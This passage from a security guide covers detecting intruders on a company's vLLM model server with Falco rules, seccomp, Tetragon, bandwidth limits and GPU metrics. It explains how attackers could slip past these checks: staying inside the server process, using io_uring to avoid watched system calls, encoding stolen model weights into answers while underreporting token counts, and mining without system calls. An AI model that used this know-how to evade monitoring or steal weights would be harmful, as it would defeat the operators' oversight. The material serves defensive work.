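A rule also must not fire during normal work. lucavauda's tests required that ordinary commands such as `ls` and `cat` produce no alerts. A rule that alerted on every library load would have failed, because those commands load the standard C library. For vLLM, the equivalent test covers a full startup, a day of real customer traffic, a restart, and everything the monitoring tools do in the meantime.

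The company has to repeat these tests whenever it updates vLLM. If the new image contains Python 3.13, the parent's path changes and the rule for programs started by vLLM no longer fires. There is no error message, so only the tests would reveal the failure. The GPU and weights rules would instead raise an alert at every startup, so the company would notice and fix them.

### A miner that raises alerts

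Suppose an intruder finds a flaw in the company's vLLM and follows the usual pattern of the mining campaigns:

| Step | Alert |
|---|---|
| Code inside vLLM's web process starts `bash` | Program that vLLM started |
| `bash` runs `curl`, which connects to the attacker's site | Unlisted connection |
| `bash` runs the downloaded miner, named after a Linux component | Program from outside the image |
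| The miner opens the GPU devices | Unlisted program opened a GPU |
| The miner connects to its pool on port 443 | Unlisted connection |

The intruder triggers all five alerts before the miner earns anything. None of Falco's miner-specific rules needs to fire, and the tricks that hid the miners in the Ray campaign don't help. Requesting only 60% of the GPUs doesn't help either, because no rule depends on load.

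If a network policy blocks outgoing connections, `curl` can't fetch the miner and the attack stops at the second step. The company still gets the alert about `bash`, and needs it, because the intruder is still inside vLLM and can try something else.

### A copier who raises none

Suppose customer 117 decides to distil the model. The customer sends a million prompts through the gateway with a valid key and gets a 500-token answer to each. The company's server could produce these answers in about 31 hours if it did nothing else.

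On the server, vLLM accepts connections from the gateway, reads requests and writes about 2 GB of text in reply. It starts no programs, opens no GPU devices or weight files, and connects to no new addresses. None of the six rules triggers an alert, for this customer or the other 199. The company would have to find this copier in the gateway's records.

The company should want the Falco rules not to fire on customer 117's requests, because the same alert would fire on a hospital or a bank that sent as many. Engineers would soon learn to ignore it.

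Falco can help with one kind of unauthorised caller, the one who reaches vLLM without going through the gateway:

```
evt.type in (accept, accept4) and in_vllm
and not fd.cnet in (gateway_networks)
```

`fd.cnet` checks the caller's address against a list of networks that the company has to define. Kubernetes' health checks come from the machine's address, so the list must include it. A thief who is inside the gateway's network or uses the gateway itself would still get through.

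### Code that stays inside the server process

A careful intruder can avoid most of the alerts in the mining example by starting no new processes. Code running inside one of the existing GPU processes already has a GPU open and a copy of a quarter of the weights. It still needs a connection to receive work or send data, so only the connection rule, of the six, might fire.

Tools that block programs have the same limit. In October 2026, researchers disclosed two flaws in PHP that let attackers run code inside the interpreter. Čermák (2026) shows in *PHP2Shell* how Runtime Enforcer, a Kubernetes tool that blocks programs not on an allowlist, can stop a hijacked interpreter from launching a shell or `curl`. Čermák adds that it can't stop code from running inside the hijacked process.

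Seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which system calls a process may make, can further restrict a container. Kubernetes can apply a seccomp profile to a container, though on many clusters the owner has to turn this on. A profile can block `unshare`, as Falco's documentation recommends for programs that don't need it. It can also block `io_uring`, a kernel interface that lets a program open files and connect to addresses without making the system calls that Falco's rules check.

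A container's seccomp profile applies from the start, so it has to allow the calls vLLM uses to launch its processes. A process can add a stricter filter to itself later but can't remove it. The company could change vLLM so that each of its processes does this once the weights have loaded. The filter would block `execve`, `execveat`, and `socket` for internet connections. Customers' requests would still work, because vLLM receives them with `accept`, which creates the connection without calling `socket`.

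Seccomp can compare only numbers, not file paths, so it can block all file opening but can't single out the weight files. Tetragon, an open-source tool from the Cilium networking project, uses eBPF to check file paths and network addresses against a policy inside the kernel. It can then kill the process or, on kernels that support it, make the call fail. Making the call fail is safer for a connection or a file, because killing the process may come too late to stop the call that triggered it.

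A wrong Tetragon policy could kill vLLM, so the company should first run each policy in report-only mode through a startup, a restart and an update. Runtime Enforcer's new drafting tool also produces policies that start in monitoring mode, and according to Castelli, it can check an existing policy against a new image before anyone deploys it.

### Weights hidden in the answers

An attacker with code running inside vLLM can send the weights out through the gateway. The attacker opens a customer account and sends ordinary-looking prompts, and the malicious code replaces the answers with pieces of the weights, encoded as text. At the kernel level, this looks the same as vLLM answering a customer.

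Encoding expands the 140 GB of weights to about 187 GB. At four characters per token, that is 47 billion tokens, for which the gateway would charge about $93,000. But the gateway takes its token counts from vLLM, and the malicious code can report ten tokens for any answer. The gateway should therefore measure the length of each answer itself, cut off any answer that exceeds the request's limit, and raise an alert when its count differs from vLLM's.

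The company can also limit how fast data leaves the vLLM pod with the Kubernetes setting `kubernetes.io/egress-bandwidth`, if the network plugin supports it. The server's answers need at most about 1 MB a second when vLLM streams each token in its own message, so a limit of 2 MB a second leaves room. If vLLM sends tokens in groups of 20, the answers need only about 70 KB a second and the company could lower the limit to 200 KB a second, but customers would then get new text about twice a second.

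| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 140 GB | Time to send a 35 GB four-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a 10 Gbit/s connection | 2 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 2 MB a second | 19 hours | 5 hours |
| 200 KB a second | 8 days | 2 days |

The limit also gives engineers time to read an alert, because at 2 MB a second a thief can copy only 2.4 GB, or 1.7% of the weights, in 20 minutes. vLLM can still load the weights at full speed, because that traffic is incoming.

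A bandwidth limit on the pod doesn't affect `kubectl cp`, because the copied data takes a different route. The company has to let as few accounts as possible run commands in the vLLM pod.

### Mining without system calls

Once a program has set up its connection to the GPU, it can submit work without further system calls, so Falco may record no useful events about a miner after its first second. If the company missed an early alert, or the mining code runs inside a vLLM process and never triggered one, only GPU measurements can reveal the miner. Sysdig recommends combining Falco with resource measurements from Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system, to find miners.

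A simple alert on high GPU load is poor at detecting cryptominers, because legitimate training jobs also keep GPUs busy. lucavauda tested one on synthetic data in which about 1.5% of the time windows contained a miner. On a score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of miners found, the alert got about 0.04. A perfect detector would score 1 and a random one about 0.015.

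lucavauda then trained a classifier on a combination of signs. Miners kept the GPU busy, held little in its memory, ran very steadily and exchanged data with few addresses. The classifier scored about 0.73. At one setting, 95% of its alarms were correct and it found 77% of the miners. Real miners would probably be harder to find, since the data was synthetic and lucavauda had designed it to contain these differences.

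Some signs of mining disappear when the miner shares a GPU with vLLM, which already fills most of the memory and exchanges data only with the gateway. The company has better evidence because it knows how much work its GPUs should be doing. When the gateway has no open requests, the GPUs should be almost idle, so high load or power use means something else is running.

A miner that runs only while customers are waiting would pass this check, but it would slow their answers. The company could send the same test prompt every hour, record how busy the server was, and look for a lasting increase in the time per token. A new version of vLLM or a change in customers' habits can also cause this, so an increase is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that a miner is running.

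The monitoring program should run outside the vLLM container so that an intruder inside the container can't alter its measurements. An intruder who escapes the container as root could alter them and stop Falco, so the company should send alerts and measurements to another machine immediately.
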